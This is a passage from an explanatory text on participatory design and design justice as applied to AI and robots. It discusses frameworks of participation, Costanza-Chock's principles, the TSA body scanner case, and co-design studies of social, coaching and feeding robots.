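Delgado and colleagues compared nine traditions, including participatory design, deliberative democracy and the mathematical study of voting, and drew out four questions to ask about any project: why participation is needed, what is open for discussion, who is involved, and what form participation takes.

For each question, a project can fall into one of four modes. Designers consult people when they collect preferences, for example by asking people to rank options. They include people when they invite them to deliberate about options that somebody else has prepared. They collaborate with people when those people help create the candidate designs. People own a project when they shape the process as well as decide the outcome.

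The housing association's tool for sorting repair requests shows how this works. Suppose the association now invites 12 tenants to three evening workshops. One reasonable way to place the project would be:

| Question | What the association does | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Why is participation needed? | Management wants fewer missed emergencies and fewer complaints | Consult |
| What is on the table? | Tenants debate three settings that the developers have prepared | Include |
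| Who is involved? | Staff choose 12 tenants from those who answer an email | Consult |
| What form does participation take? | Tenants and designers draft a new reporting form together | Collaborate |

On the strictest setting, the tool treats 20 of the 300 daily messages as emergencies and misses three real ones a week. On the loosest, it treats 60 as emergencies and misses one a month, but plumbers are so busy that a dripping tap waits two weeks longer. Tenants can sensibly debate which setting to use without knowing how the model works. However, they cannot propose hiring two more dispatchers instead, and those who struggle to read email will probably not attend.

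If the association published genuine photographs of tenants and designers sketching together, viewers would probably overestimate the tenants' influence. To own the project, tenants would need to choose their own representatives, help set the agenda, and decide whether to use AI at all, and the association would have to be bound by their decision.

Delgado and colleagues built the framework to describe how much influence people have, and they do not assume that every project should aim for ownership. When they applied it to published AI projects, they classed most as consulting.

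### A Scandinavian proposal for AI

Researchers based mainly at Aarhus University, where part of UTOPIA took place, have adapted the tradition to AI. Elmqvist, Hoggan and colleagues (2025), in *Participatory AI*, argue that AI now threatens people's control over intellectual work, much as earlier automation did with manual work. Their approach to human-centred AI has five principles:

- Designers and communities learn from each other.
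- They explore several possible futures and do not treat any one form of AI as inevitable.
- They study the tools and habits that an AI system will join.
- They strengthen groups as well as individuals, and treat AI as an instrument for people to use.
- They recognise that design is political and share decisions with groups that have less power.

Designers then apply these principles to four difficulties with AI: developers shape a model's behaviour indirectly, through data; the data may pass through many devices and companies; the model's outputs are hard to predict; and automation can leave people with less control over their work. Elmqvist and colleagues focus on systems that developers adapt from large general-purpose models. Training the largest of those models can cost more than a billion dollars, which they consider out of reach for any community project.

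One of their five cases comes from the toy company LEGO, where quality inspectors measure bricks to catch production errors. Through visits and workshops with the inspectors, researchers learned that many measurement errors involved nearly symmetrical pieces, which are easy to measure from the wrong side. The researchers proposed a system that would recognise each piece and show where to measure it, and they demonstrated glasses, projections and screens. The inspectors rejected the glasses, and further experiments led to a display built into the tabletop. The researchers alone chose the AI methods.

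Another case is a start-up that sells local weather forecasts to farmers. Its probability maps were more accurate than the sharp radar images farmers were used to, but farmers thought they looked worse. After workshops with farmers, the company settled on a design between the two. It also put a farmer on its advisory board. Farmers decide where to place the weather stations in their fields, but the company owns the stations and the data, and larger farms are better equipped to benefit.

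Participation improved the products in these cases. Elmqvist and colleagues also infer that involving people early saves money later. That is plausible for the glasses, since the inspectors ruled them out before anyone had fully developed them, but there was no comparison project without workshops. To illustrate the approach, the researchers chose cases they already knew, so the cases do not test it.

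The cases are weaker as examples of democracy. Elmqvist and colleagues say that the LEGO project had no deep democratic aspects, and that experts often keep control of technical decisions about AI. They conclude that people's influence is fragile unless bodies such as unions or professional associations back it, a view similar to the Norwegian metalworkers' starting point.

### Managers in the room, experts in charge

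People invited to a meeting may not be able to speak freely. A nurse may not want to admit in front of her manager that she switches the delivery robot off when the ward is busy. Costanza-Chock takes this objection from Asaro's history of participatory design, *Transforming Society by Transforming Technology* (2000). Even experienced researchers can miss the problem. In a later project at the Danish labour inspectorate, Bødker and colleagues worked with both managers and staff, and afterwards warned how easily everyone can be "seduced by a friendly atmosphere until the real power issues show up".

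The union movement responded by letting workers prepare separately. Kraft and Bansler describe a model in which union members form their own study group, often with outside consultants, and work out their demands before they meet management. Otherwise, their representatives on a company's project team risk becoming "hostages" with no real influence. The model takes a lot of time and money, and it assumes that the people affected have an organisation, as nurses usually do but patients in the corridor may not.

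Keeping managers out also has a drawback, because workers can prepare on their own but somebody eventually has to negotiate with the people who run the organisation. UTOPIA's researchers openly sided with the union, and Aftonbladet's management later declined to reorganise the work as the researchers had planned.

Asaro also objects that engineers and designers can use their expertise to steer the process. They choose the exercises, explain what is feasible and write up the results. Mutual learning is partly meant to counter this, because people who understand the technology are better able to challenge a claim that "the system can't do that". Some researchers also urge designers to reflect on their own power, and to spend less time designing and more time creating the conditions for others to design. Delgado and colleagues caution that reflection alone may not be enough.

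Experts also have to make some decisions. The LEGO inspectors probably lost little by leaving the choice of neural network to the researchers. The housing association's emergency setting is different, because this number in the software determines who waits for a plumber. Developers can explain such choices to tenants in terms of missed leaks and days of delay, and let them add options as well as pick from a list.

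Some participants may still have less influence than others. Asaro notes that managers and unions have often undervalued jobs traditionally done by women, and that this bias can carry over into design, as it arguably did with UTOPIA's typists. The Florence project (1984–87) in Norway set out to build computer systems around nurses' knowledge, partly because most nurses were women. The project involved at least two hospital wards, and because the wards depended on several professions, it also included doctors and nursing assistants. The hospital kept using the pilot system after the project ended. Bjerknes and Bratteteig, who had worked on Florence, nevertheless judged that it had not supported workplace democracy, because it centred on one profession and particular tasks rather than the whole workplace.

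## Design justice: leadership by the people most harmed

The UTOPIA project gave graphic workers a say over new technology, but not the typists whose jobs were also at stake. Advocates of design justice start with people in the typists' position, who are harmed by a design but have little influence over it. They want these people to lead design projects and own the results.

### From a workshop to a book

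In June 2015, 30 designers, artists, technologists and community organisers took part in a workshop at the Allied Media Conference, an annual Detroit meeting of people who use media for political organising. Many designers already practised "design for good", but the workshop's organisers worried that well-meaning projects could still reproduce inequality. The participants drafted principles that might prevent this. The Design Justice Network, which grew out of the workshop, issued the current version of the principles in 2018 and calls it a living document.

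Sasha Costanza-Chock, a media scholar and designer then at MIT, served on the network's steering committee and set out its ideas in the 2020 book *Design Justice*. Costanza-Chock credits the network with the term and the main ideas. By the time of the book, more than 300 people and organisations had adopted the principles.

The book describes design justice as both a way of analysing how design distributes benefits and burdens between groups, and a community that wants a fairer distribution. The community also wants meaningful participation in design decisions and recognition for the design traditions of local, Indigenous and diasporic communities. Someone could accept the analysis and still doubt that communities should run design projects.

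In a 2018 conference paper, also called *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock gives the approach a procedural aim, that marginalised communities take part in every stage of design, and a distributive one, that resources and power end up more evenly spread.

### The ten principles

Three of the principles concern the purpose of design. Designers should use it to sustain and heal communities and to seek liberation from oppressive systems. They should work towards solutions that exploit nobody and reconnect people with the earth and each other. They should also put a design's impact on the community ahead of the designer's intentions. Under this last principle, a hospital that bought a delivery robot to reduce how far its nurses walk would still be responsible for the robot getting in patients' way.

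Another three principles concern who leads. Designers should centre the voices of the people directly affected by the outcome, and treat everyone as an expert on their own lived experience, meaning what they know about a problem from having it. They should also expect change to emerge from an accountable and accessible process, rather than arrive at the end of it. "Centre" is vague, since a team could claim to centre tenants' voices after interviewing them at length. The 2018 paper states more definitely that those most affected should "lead and own" the work.

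Two principles cover the designer's role, which is to facilitate rather than act as the expert, and to share design knowledge and tools with the community. Skill still matters, and Costanza-Chock expects a team with one good illustrator to let that person draw the illustrations.

The principles call for sustainable outcomes that the community leads and controls. This goes well beyond what most participatory projects offer and corresponds to the strongest of the four modes of participation Delgado and colleagues identified.

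Designers should look for what already works in a community before they seek a new solution. *Design Justice* draws on interviews with 109 Americans who use technology for social justice. One described an iPad self-assessment tool for elderly people that failed completely, whereas a printed brochure did much better.

The principles can conflict. A project might include everyone and pay them fairly but produce something useless, and people might love a product whose designers consulted nobody. Costanza-Chock concedes that nobody can fully resolve this tension. The principles also include no procedure for checking whether signatories follow them.

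### Intersectionality and the matrix of domination

In 1989 the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw published an article about Black women whose discrimination claims had failed in American courts. As *Design Justice* recounts, one group had sued General Motors. The court found that the company did not discriminate against women, because it hired white women. It also found too little evidence of discrimination against Black people, because the company hired Black men for its production line. The law prohibited discrimination by race or by sex, but the court did not recognise a claim by Black women that combined the two.

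Crenshaw called her alternative "intersectionality". She argued that systems such as racism and sexism act together, so analysing one at a time can miss what happens to people who face both. Some invented hiring figures show how:

| Applicants | Number | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 80 (20%) |
| White women | 300 | 60 (20%) |
| Black men | 250 | 50 (20%) |
| Black women | 50 | 0 (0%) |

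The employer rejected every Black woman who applied, but an auditor who compared only women with men, or only Black applicants with white applicants, would find gaps that look small. The employer hired 17% of women and 20% of men, and the gap between Black and white applicants was almost the same.

Looking at the smaller group separately doesn't always show whether an employer discriminated. If only ten Black women had applied, an employer that gave everyone the same 20% chance of being hired would still have rejected all ten about 11% of the time. Crenshaw described cases in which courts allowed Black women to use only data about Black women, who were usually too few to support a statistical claim.

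The sociologist Patricia Hill Collins introduced a related idea, the matrix of domination, in her 1990 book *Black Feminist Thought*. It refers to race, class, gender and other systems of inequality that act together. Each person's position in the matrix brings some mixture of advantage and penalty. Costanza-Chock's version includes white supremacy, capitalism, ableism (the systematic disadvantaging of disabled people), settler colonialism and heteropatriarchy (the dominance of men and of heterosexuality).

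Collins distinguished three levels at which people experience and resist these systems, and Costanza-Chock applies each to design. At the personal level, a form with only two gender options may deny who somebody is. At the community level, a social network's moderation rules help some groups flourish but silence others. At the institutional level, governments and companies decide which designs to fund.

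The matrix is more useful for finding questions than for answering them. It can prompt the makers of a hospital robot to check how well it works for an elderly patient who uses a walker and speaks no English. They would still have to test the robot to find out whether she fares worse than other patients.

### The argument for community leadership

The case for design justice can be set out in five steps:

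1. Design distributes benefits and burdens, and marginalised people often get more of the burdens.
2. Designers tend to imagine users like themselves, and markets favour profitable users.
3. Designers who centre their existing users therefore repeat past exclusion.
4. Outsiders cannot reliably imagine the lived experience of those left out.
5. The people most affected should therefore lead design and own its results.

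*Design Justice* uses the spirometer, which measures lung capacity, as an example of how design distributes benefits and burdens. Early lung specialists believed race determined lung capacity, so manufacturers built a "race correction" into the device. When 15,000 asbestos workers sued their employer in 1999, this correction meant Black workers had to show worse lung function than white workers to qualify for compensation. The sociologist Ruha Benjamin uses the case to show how a machine's settings can preserve an old belief about race.

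One objection is that every design suits some people better than others, and that this is often harmless. Scissors that hurt left-handed people are a nuisance, but few would call them oppressive. Costanza-Chock largely agrees, and defends the sleeping loft of a house in Uruguay even though many people could not climb its steep ladder. The house's narrow front door and raised threshold are worse, because they make the whole house hard to enter in a wheelchair. It is reasonable to ask designers to decide deliberately who will benefit and who will lose out, and to say so, but this leaves open which distributions are unjust.

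Huff and Cooper found in 1987 that designers of educational software assumed the child using it would be a boy unless someone specified girls. Later studies cited by Costanza-Chock found that designers from marginalised groups often make similar assumptions, which suggests that hiring a more varied team will not solve the problem alone.

Even designers who notice a neglected group may find it unprofitable to serve. The French company Carmat developed an artificial heart that fitted 86% of men's chests but only 20% of women's. It said a smaller model would take significant investment and several years. The management scholar Eric von Hippel argues more generally that companies tend to neglect small groups because they save money by selling the same product to everyone. Companies can also easily neglect groups with little money to spend.

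Companies can also make money by serving people their competitors have ignored, but this works best when those people can choose what to buy. Women who need an artificial heart might attract a rival manufacturer. Patients who encounter a hospital's robot in a corridor do not buy it, so a company gains little by pleasing them.

**The spiral of exclusion.** People who cannot use a product tend to leave, and designers then learn from those who remain. Suppose a housing website tests two versions on 800 English speakers and 200 Spanish speakers. When the site opens in English, 90% of the English speakers stay but only 40% of the Spanish speakers do, a total of 800 people. When it first asks visitors to choose a language, 80% of the English speakers and 70% of the Spanish speakers stay, a total of 780.

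The English version wins by 20 people, and Spanish speakers drop from a fifth of users to a tenth of those who stay. If the company repeats the test on 1,000 people with these new proportions, the English version wins by 60. The designers could honestly report that they followed the evidence from their users both times.

A human-centred designer could break this spiral by recruiting people who had left or never joined, in line with ISO's instruction to identify every relevant group. The spiral is therefore a good argument against testing only current customers, but it does little to undermine human-centred design done well. Costanza-Chock objects partly that companies choose whom to centre without acknowledging the choice. ISO's documentation could expose that choice, but the company would still be the one making it.

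### Personas and simulated disability

Designers who cannot or will not involve the people affected often use a proxy instead. A common one is the persona, a short profile of a fictional user with a name and a picture. For the hospital robot, designers might invent Margaret, a 74-year-old who uses a walker and is nervous about technology, and ask whether each proposal would suit her.

*Design Justice* cites evidence that personas help designers keep the intended use in mind, and allows that they may be worthwhile when careful research or community members supply the details. Costanza-Chock objects to designers making personas up, or generating them with a website that produces random profiles. The team may then build its own stereotypes into the product while believing that it has been inclusive. For example, designers might give the robot a soothing voice because their invented patient,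 Margaret, is nervous, when actual patients with walkers mainly want it to stay on one side of the corridor and could tell the designers so.

There is little direct evidence on this point. When writing the book, Costanza-Chock could find no systematic study of whether diverse personas make designs less discriminatory, and none comparing invented personas with having diverse users on the team. The criticism therefore rests mainly on reasoning about how personas work. It is strongest against invented personas, and much weaker against those that a team bases on interviews and then checks with the people they describe.

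Disability simulation is another way of imagining a user. A designer without a disability might spend an hour in a wheelchair to learn what using one is like. Costanza-Chock reports that a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, discredited the practice.

Trying out a wheelchair to learn what disability is like misleads designers for two main reasons. Beginners lack the skills that wheelchair users develop over years, so they overestimate how limiting the disability is. People who normally walk are also likely to look for ways to make disabled people move as others do. After a tiring hour getting around a hospital in a wheelchair, a designer might want to invent a chair that climbs stairs, whereas an experienced wheelchair user might prefer that the hospital install a second lift.

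The design theorist D. E. Wittkower, whom Costanza-Chock quotes on this point, still thinks it is worthwhile for designers to consider systematically how different people might experience a product. This can catch obvious mistakes, such as a soap dispenser that responds only to light skin. But he does not think it can replace working with the people themselves, because designers have trouble anticipating experiences they have never had.

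Designers can also learn about other people's lives through observation, interviews and tests, without having to imagine them. Lived experience also has gaps. The housing association's dispatchers liked a tool that made them miss emergencies, and only a test revealed the problem. Collins herself held that each group's knowledge is partial. A wheelchair user who knows a great deal about lifts may know very little about how a blind patient would notice the robot.

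### From lived experience to leadership

If outsiders miss a lot, a design team needs the knowledge of the people affected, but it could get that knowledge by hiring them or paying them as advisers. This argument therefore doesn't show that they should lead and own the project. *Design Justice* offers several other reasons for that.

One reason for the people most harmed to lead design is that advisers are easy to ignore. A hospital can pay disabled patients for their advice and then overrule them, so the patients may need formal power for their knowledge to affect the design. This justifies giving them a veto or a share of the votes. Whether they need to lead depends on how often weaker arrangements fail.

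Another argument for community leadership is that community members often supply ideas while professional designers and their employers keep the profits, patents and credit. Costanza-Chock calls such projects extractive. But a company could share profits and credit by contract and still run the project, so this is a better argument for fair payment than for leadership.

Another argument for user leadership is that it can save effort. Von Hippel found that users do a large share of innovation themselves, partly because modifying a product can take less effort than explaining their needs to its manufacturer. Costanza-Chock adds that explaining is harder when the people in charge lead very different lives from the users. This is a good reason to let disabled people adapt their own equipment, but it applies less to a hospital robot, which patients cannot rebuild during a two-day stay.

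The remaining reason is moral. Costanza-Chock thinks people have a right to democratic control over what shapes their lives. That right alone would give a say to everyone a system affects. To conclude that those most harmed should lead, one must also believe that their claims take priority, perhaps because they have been overruled so often. Many people would accept this, but it is a claim about justice that the first four steps do not establish.

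Critics also worry that communities would design by committee and produce something mediocre. Costanza-Chock replies that a community can delegate decisions to skilled people, and that committees set the technical standards for the web. Critics worry about delay too. The reply is that design justice teams can sometimes work quickly, and that a fairer result may justify a slower process. A slower process is easier to accept for a new park than for a hospital waiting to replace a dangerous machine.

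### The airport body scanner

*Design Justice* opens with its author, Costanza-Chock, going through airport security in Detroit in June 2017, on the way home from the Allied Media Conference. Costanza-Chock is transgender and nonbinary (neither simply a man nor a woman). The checkpoint had a millimetre-wave scanner, which uses radio waves to detect objects under clothing.

Before each scan, an officer pressed a blue button for a man or a pink one for a woman. The National Law Review similarly describes officers choosing based on how they think a traveller presents. The software then compared the traveller's body with a statistical norm for that sex and highlighted any unusual area in yellow on an outline of a person.

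The scanner flagged Costanza-Chock's groin when set to female, and would have flagged the chest if set to male. After an alarm, an officer of the gender the traveller presents as normally does a pat-down, but the procedure recognised only two genders. A male officer said he would do the search. The woman operating the scanner stopped him and asked for Costanza-Chock's preference, then did the search herself, looking uncomfortable, in front of a queue of passengers.

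All of this could happen without anyone being hostile, because the assumption that there are two kinds of body was built into the buttons, the software and the rules for searches. A considerate officer could only soften its effects.

The story also illustrates the matrix of domination. As a white American citizen with a job at MIT, Costanza-Chock expected embarrassment but did not fear detention or deportation. Airport security causes different problems for other travellers, including Black women whose hair officers search, Sikh men and Muslim women who cover their heads, and disabled people with prostheses. A Black transgender woman with a prosthetic leg could set off several alarms for unrelated reasons.

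Costanza-Chock's account is one person's experience, but other evidence supports it. The GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reported in 2022 that officials at four airports and representatives of seven outside organisations thought the scanners could flag some passengers, including transgender people, for extra screening more often than others. These were informed opinions rather than measured alarm rates.

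A human-centred designer would need to consider the passengers the scanner affects as well as the officers, who are its users in ISO's sense. The designer would then include transgender passengers in the tests, count false alarms for each group and revise the software until it worked without the two buttons.

The Transportation Security Administration, which runs US airport checkpoints, eventually did something similar. TSA (2022) announced that it was working with the manufacturer on a gender-neutral algorithm, and FedScoop reported a budget of $18.6 million to develop, test and install it. According to TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* page, the agency also introduced less invasive checks for alarms in sensitive areas in May 2022, and planned to install the new software everywhere by the end of June 2023. TSA expected to halve false alarms overall, but a careful designer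 would also want the false alarm rate for transgender passengers.

A participatory designer would involve travellers' organisations and screening officers in deciding the requirements. Together they could negotiate how sensitive the scanner should be, since a less sensitive one would lead to fewer needless searches but miss more weapons. They might also agree to let travellers choose who searches them, which would help even if the software stayed the same.

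The public's formal role was much smaller than this. TSA issued the rule that permits the scanners, *Passenger Screening Using Advanced Imaging Technology* (2016), because a federal appeals court had ordered the agency to take public comment. On Arnstein's ladder, this kind of consultation is a form of tokenism.

An advocate of design justice would want the travellers who are searched most often to lead the project. They would probably define the problem more broadly than gender, because new software for transgender passengers might not help a man in a turban. They could also ask whether checkpoints need to compare bodies with a norm at all, since airports already have walk-through metal detectors, and they might conclude that nobody should build the scanner.

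Ownership is harder to apply here because it is unclear what it would mean for transgender travellers to own a checkpoint, though their organisations could control the test data or be able to veto software changes. Leadership also seems easier to justify for some decisions than others. The people officers search most are well placed to decide how a search should happen. But the scanner's sensitivity affects the safety of everyone on the plane, so other passengers could reasonably expect a say in it.

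TSA called its 2022 changes "a direct result of close partnership with community stakeholders". If that is accurate, groups without ownership or control helped change both the software and the searches, which counts against the idea that only community leadership works. But the announcement came nearly five years after the search in Detroit, and the agency had to pay to change machines it had already installed. Involving the same groups at the start might have avoided much of the harm and the cost.

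### How a team would work differently from one following ISO 9241-210

A team could satisfy ISO's standard and follow the principles of design justice at the same time, but the principles would add several demands:

| | Under ISO 9241-210 | Under design justice |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Usually a system that a company or buyer wants | A problem that a community is already working on |
| Decisions | The developer or buyer can keep them | The people most affected lead, and designers facilitate |
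| Tests | Whether specified users can reach specified goals | Also how results differ between intersecting groups |
| Ownership | Outside the method | The community owns or shares the results |

Costanza-Chock advises designers to approach community organisations, find out what they are doing and ask how design could help. The housing association's designers would therefore go to a tenants' group before anyone had proposed using AI for repairs. The tenants might ask for more plumbers, or for a way to see whether the association had ignored earlier complaints.

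The team would also write down who holds power. *Design Justice* recommends both a formal agreement on roles, decisions and ownership, and funding so that people can afford to take part. For the repair tool, the team might pay tenants for their time and give them a majority on the group that sets the emergency threshold. The agreement would also have to cover who owns the messages that developers use to train the model.

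During testing, the team would compare older tenants, non-English speakers, and narrower groups such as older tenants who speak little English. If two groups preferred different versions, the team would have to decide openly which to favour. A human-centred team could run the same comparisons if its developer chose to.

The team could evaluate the finished tool with three questions from one of the network's guides: who took part in the design, who benefited and who was harmed. These questions are much less precise than ISO's measures of effectiveness and efficiency, and two honest evaluators could answer them differently, but they cover things a usability test can miss. If dispatchers caught 95% of emergencies but tenants without internet access waited longer than before, the tool could meet all its usability requirements and still harm those tenants.

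## How the approaches are applied to robots

The graphic workers in the UTOPIA project could judge a computer system using a cardboard printer and a wooden mouse. A cardboard robot would show a nurse how much of the corridor the machine takes up, but not how it responds when a patient stumbles in front of it. Designers have to build a moving robot and let people get close to it to find that out.

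A robot's body makes it riskier than most software. It can hit someone or trap them in a doorway, and it shares space with people who never chose to use it, such as pedestrians who pass a delivery robot on the pavement.

Changing a robot's body is expensive. In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues put the cost of their robot at $50,000 and that of an earlier research system at $400,000. If testers find that an arm is too short, the team needs new parts and has to repeat its safety checks. Many researchers therefore buy a finished robot and invite people to design only what it says and does. These participants have no say in the robot's body and seldom have a say in whether a robot is the right solution.

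### Older adults and social robots

A social robot is built mainly to interact with people, usually by talking. *Steps Toward Participatory Design of Social Robots* (Lee, Šabanović and colleagues, 2017) describes a project with older adults who had depression. They gave interviews and took part in five workshops. The researchers wanted mutual learning, as in UTOPIA, and developed ideas for robots from problems that the participants had raised themselves. The project produced concepts and advice on method, but no working robot.

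Later projects with similar groups had different aims. Randall, Bennett and colleagues (2019), in *More than just friends*, studied how older adults with depression used robots in their homes. Collins, Henkel and colleagues held three sets of workshops with clinicians and people with depression, and wrote guidelines for a therapeutic robot.

People can learn only a little about how a robot fits into daily life from a few workshops. *Long-Term Co-Design Guidelines* (Ostrowski, Breazeal and Park, 2021) describes seven sessions spread over a year with 28 people aged 70 to 94 in three American states. Participants first gave an interview and made pictures of the relationship they imagined having with a robot. Each then lived for at least a month with Jibo, a talking tabletop robot with a screen for a face. Afterwards they discussed the experience, programmed some of Jibo's interactions, voted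 on priorities for future robots and gave a final interview. About 64% completed every session.

People who lived with the robot Jibo formed opinions they could hardly have formed from a drawing. One participant loved its morning greetings. Another said its presence "went from sort of cute to creepy" because it kept moving and turning to follow people. By the end, participants wanted to know why the robot moved as it did and to decide how much personal data to give it in return for a more personal service.

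The participants had less influence than the word "co-designers" suggests. The researchers had picked seven possible uses for a home robot, such as monitoring health and managing money, before the first session. Participants could change Jibo's scripts during the programming session and say what they wanted from the next robot, but nobody had committed to building it. One participant had looked forward to being part of something "that's actually going to be developed". Ostrowski and colleagues acknowledge that future studies still need to put the guidelines into practice.

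The year-long format at least allows for how much people have to learn. Hsu, Stafford and colleagues (2024) point out in *Give it Time* that earlier projects had not analysed what older adults learn over repeated sessions, or how this helps them give useful feedback. Researchers' assumptions matter too. *Ageism, Power, and Gaps* (2025) calls for more attention to how ageism and unequal power influence the robots designed for older adults.

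Some workshops lead to a prototype robot. For *Socially Assistive Robots and Sensory Feedback for Engaging Older Adults*, Nault, Baillie and Broz held a workshop with older adults and therapists about robots for mental exercises, then evaluated a prototype. Even in projects like this, engineers normally write the program that controls what the robot does from moment to moment.

### Teaching a robot on the job

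In *LEADOR*, Winkle, Senft and Lemaignan (2021) argue that much of what participants know is lost when engineers are handed the programming. Winkle had earlier found that rehabilitation therapists respond to each patient largely by intuition. The therapists could give general advice about encouraging patients, but an engineer could not easily turn that advice into rules for a robot.

LEADOR, short for Led-by-Experts Automation and Design Of Robots, is a method for letting such experts shape the robot's behaviour directly. It has five steps:

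1. Researchers study the setting and define the problem with the people involved.
2. Together they decide how the robot will interact with people, and choose or design its body.
3. They specify what the robot can do, what information it can use and how the expert will teach it.
4. Engineers build the system and the teaching tool.
5. The expert teaches the robot on site, while it works with real users, until it can act alone.

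A fitness instructor might teach a robot to coach runners on a treadmill. At first, he chooses all its actions on a screen. When a runner slows down, he selects "encourage", and the software stores his choice together with the runner's speed and the time since the robot last spoke. When a similar situation arises, the robot suggests encouragement, and the instructor can approve or correct it. Because he sees the suggestions, he can tell what the robot has learned and decide when to stop supervising it. If it later starts nagging people, he can go back to teaching it.

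Winkle and colleagues derived the method from work on two robots. A psychologist taught the first, a school robot, to support children aged 8 to 10 in a game about food chains. The teaching took place with 25 of the 75 children in the study. The researchers had made the early design decisions themselves, so the project mainly tested on-site teaching.

The second robot coached people through Couch to 5K, a running programme from the British health service. One fitness instructor helped refine the problem and design the robot's actions and the screen used to teach it. He then taught the robot and took part in the evaluation. Both robots later worked autonomously. Winkle and colleagues report that teaching the robot coach on site had advantages over giving it rules devised by the expert.

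The instructor had far more control over his robot than the 28 older adults had over future home robots, but he was not the person it coached. LEADOR distinguishes "domain experts", such as therapists and teachers, from "target users", such as patients and children. Users can contribute to the early steps, but the expert teaches the robot. A good instructor knows a lot about runners, but a runner who finds the robot's encouragement humiliating may not tell him. A hospital that let nurses teach its delivery robot how to pass patients would face the same problem.

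### A feeding arm with disabled co-researchers

Disabled people have often tested feeding robots that other people designed. *Active Robot-Assisted Feeding with a General-Purpose Mobile Manipulator* (2019) describes a recognisably human-centred design process, in which nine able-bodied people tried the robot, followed by eight people who had difficulty feeding themselves. Henry Evans, who has quadriplegia, also used it at home.

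Two men with quadriplegia, Tyler Schrenk and Jonathan Ko, had a larger role at the University of Washington. They were "community researchers" on the feeding robot described by Nanavati and colleagues, and co-authored the paper. Schrenk met the team in 2018 and became a community researcher in 2021. He said that for a long time he let only his mother feed him and otherwise went without food. If a robot fed him, he said, "it would be me feeding me". He also co-authored *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), which is about using such a robot when eating with other people. He died months before a planned trial in his home, and Ko, his friend, continued the work.

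The team held regular meetings with the community researchers, who described their meals, learned about the technology and helped revise the system. The team and Schrenk listed 15 things that could go wrong during a meal, such as the user coughing or getting drawn into a conversation, food falling off the fork, or the network failing. Schrenk observed that users could deal with many of these problems themselves if they could retry a movement, steer the arm and adapt it to their surroundings. He also helped write the design principles, which included user control and customisability.

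The resulting robot arm has a fork and a camera, and attaches to a wheelchair or a hospital table. The user opens an app on their own phone or tablet and taps a piece of food in a live picture of the plate. Software suggests three possible outlines of the piece, and the user picks one. The arm then spears the food and, by default, waits until the user is ready. Users can pause at any point, go back a step or steer the arm themselves. In some earlier systems, the robot controlled the sequence.

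The arm can stop automatically, so its safety does not depend on the user reacting in time. As the fork approaches the face, the arm stops if it meets a force above one newton, roughly the weight of a small apple. A separate program checks 60 times a second that the force sensor and emergency button are working, and the arm stops if it receives no all-clear from that program for half a second.

In 2024, Ko and five other people with motor impairments each used the robot to eat a meal in a campus cafeteria, office or conference room. The robot picked up food on 137 of 182 attempts, or 75%, which was below the 80% that users in an earlier study had considered good enough. The rate for individual meals ranged from 65% to 88%. Each bite typically took one to two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Researchers had to intervene at least once in every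 meal, for example to move the plate or restart software.

Most of the six nevertheless felt more independent and more in control with the robot than when a caregiver fed them. Their usability scores ranged from A+ to F. The man who gave it an F could sometimes feed himself using his own technique, and thought the robot would be more useful to others.

Ko then used the arm at home for five days and fed himself all ten planned meals. On its own, the arm picked up at least 80% of the bites in five meals and brought at least 80% to his mouth in six. For the rest, he combined automatic movement with steering the arm himself. In the University of Washington's *Assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025), Ko says lighting "is something you really don't think about when you're eating". The lighting in his home often confused the software that looked for his face. Reflections from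 his forehead once caused so many false detections that a caregiver put a cap on him.

When face detection failed altogether, Ko had to steer the fork to his mouth through a tiring series of small movements. He got around this by changing the arm's resting position so that turning a single joint would bring the fork to him. The researchers had not anticipated this workaround, which was possible only because they had followed Schrenk's advice about control. But Ko did not want to control everything. When the team discussed letting him customise the robot's map of obstacles, he told them to "totally automate that".

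The home trial also showed the robot's limits. Ko could eat while watching television or while his caregiver did the laundry, but not while working, because he types by dictation and cannot dictate with his mouth full. One caregiver thought the robot restricted his diet too much. Ko expected to use it for foods such as pizza but not for ramen, and only if his caregivers could set it up quickly enough.

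Researchers set up the robot, cut the food and monitored the software at every meal, so the trial does not show that Ko could rely on the robot without them. He had also helped develop the robot, and other users might not have persisted as he did. The team is still working on the robot's limitations. Rainbolt and Sathanur (2026) collected users' views on adding a spoon, including concerns about spills and portion sizes.

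Schrenk and Ko had a great deal of influence by the standards of most robot projects. Ownership, another aim of design justice, is harder to assess. The software and custom hardware are open source, so a disability organisation could copy or change them. But the system costs $50,000, several times the price of the commercial feeding robots Obi ($8,625) and Neater Eater ($6,500).

### Design justice with social robots

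Other researchers have explicitly set out to apply design justice, and several of them use the Social Robot Co-Design Canvases. A group fills in these worksheets while planning a robot, covering subjects such as the problem, the environment, and the robot's form and behaviour. Minja Axelsson and colleagues developed the canvases over seven rounds, with feedback from 97 people. The ethics canvas covers physical safety, data security, transparency, equality across users, emotional consideration and behaviour enforcement. The canvases make it harder to forget a subject, but a company can still ignore what people write on them.

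Markelius (2024), in *An Empirical Design Justice Approach to Identifying Ethical Considerations*, combined the canvases with questions from design justice. The participants were nine adults aged 18 to 40, and Markelius deliberately included Indigenous, queer and disabled people. They came to a laboratory in Gothenburg, Sweden, for three individual sessions over two weeks. There they worked with Furhat, a robot head with a projected face that used the language model GPT-3.5 to converse.

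In the first session, participants chose the robot's face, voice, name and personality. In the next two sessions, they considered their relationship with it, who should control its data and what its terms of service should include. Most co-design does not cover terms of service, so people may choose a robot's voice without ever discussing what the company may do with recordings of their own voices.

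The conversations exposed problems that a test of speech recognition would not detect. Six of the nine participants reported some emotional disruption, such as sadness or anger. An autistic participant disliked the robot's constant eye contact, and a woman said its long speeches reminded her of men talking over her. The robot's expressions suited what it was saying in English and Swedish but seemed random in Swahili. Some participants were reluctant to choose any race or gender for the robot because they feared reinforcing stereotypes.

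All nine participants worried about how a company might use their data, though six wanted the robot to collect some so that it could get to know them. Participants generally thought the data should stay on the robot, where the developer could not access it. They could give their own robot a new character, but nobody was obliged to follow the terms they proposed. Markelius had also chosen the robot, the questions and the method of analysis. The study therefore used design justice to examine a technology, without having a community lead the work. Markelius adds that some participants found the more abstract questions hard to understand, which is a problem for a method that is supposed to widen participation.

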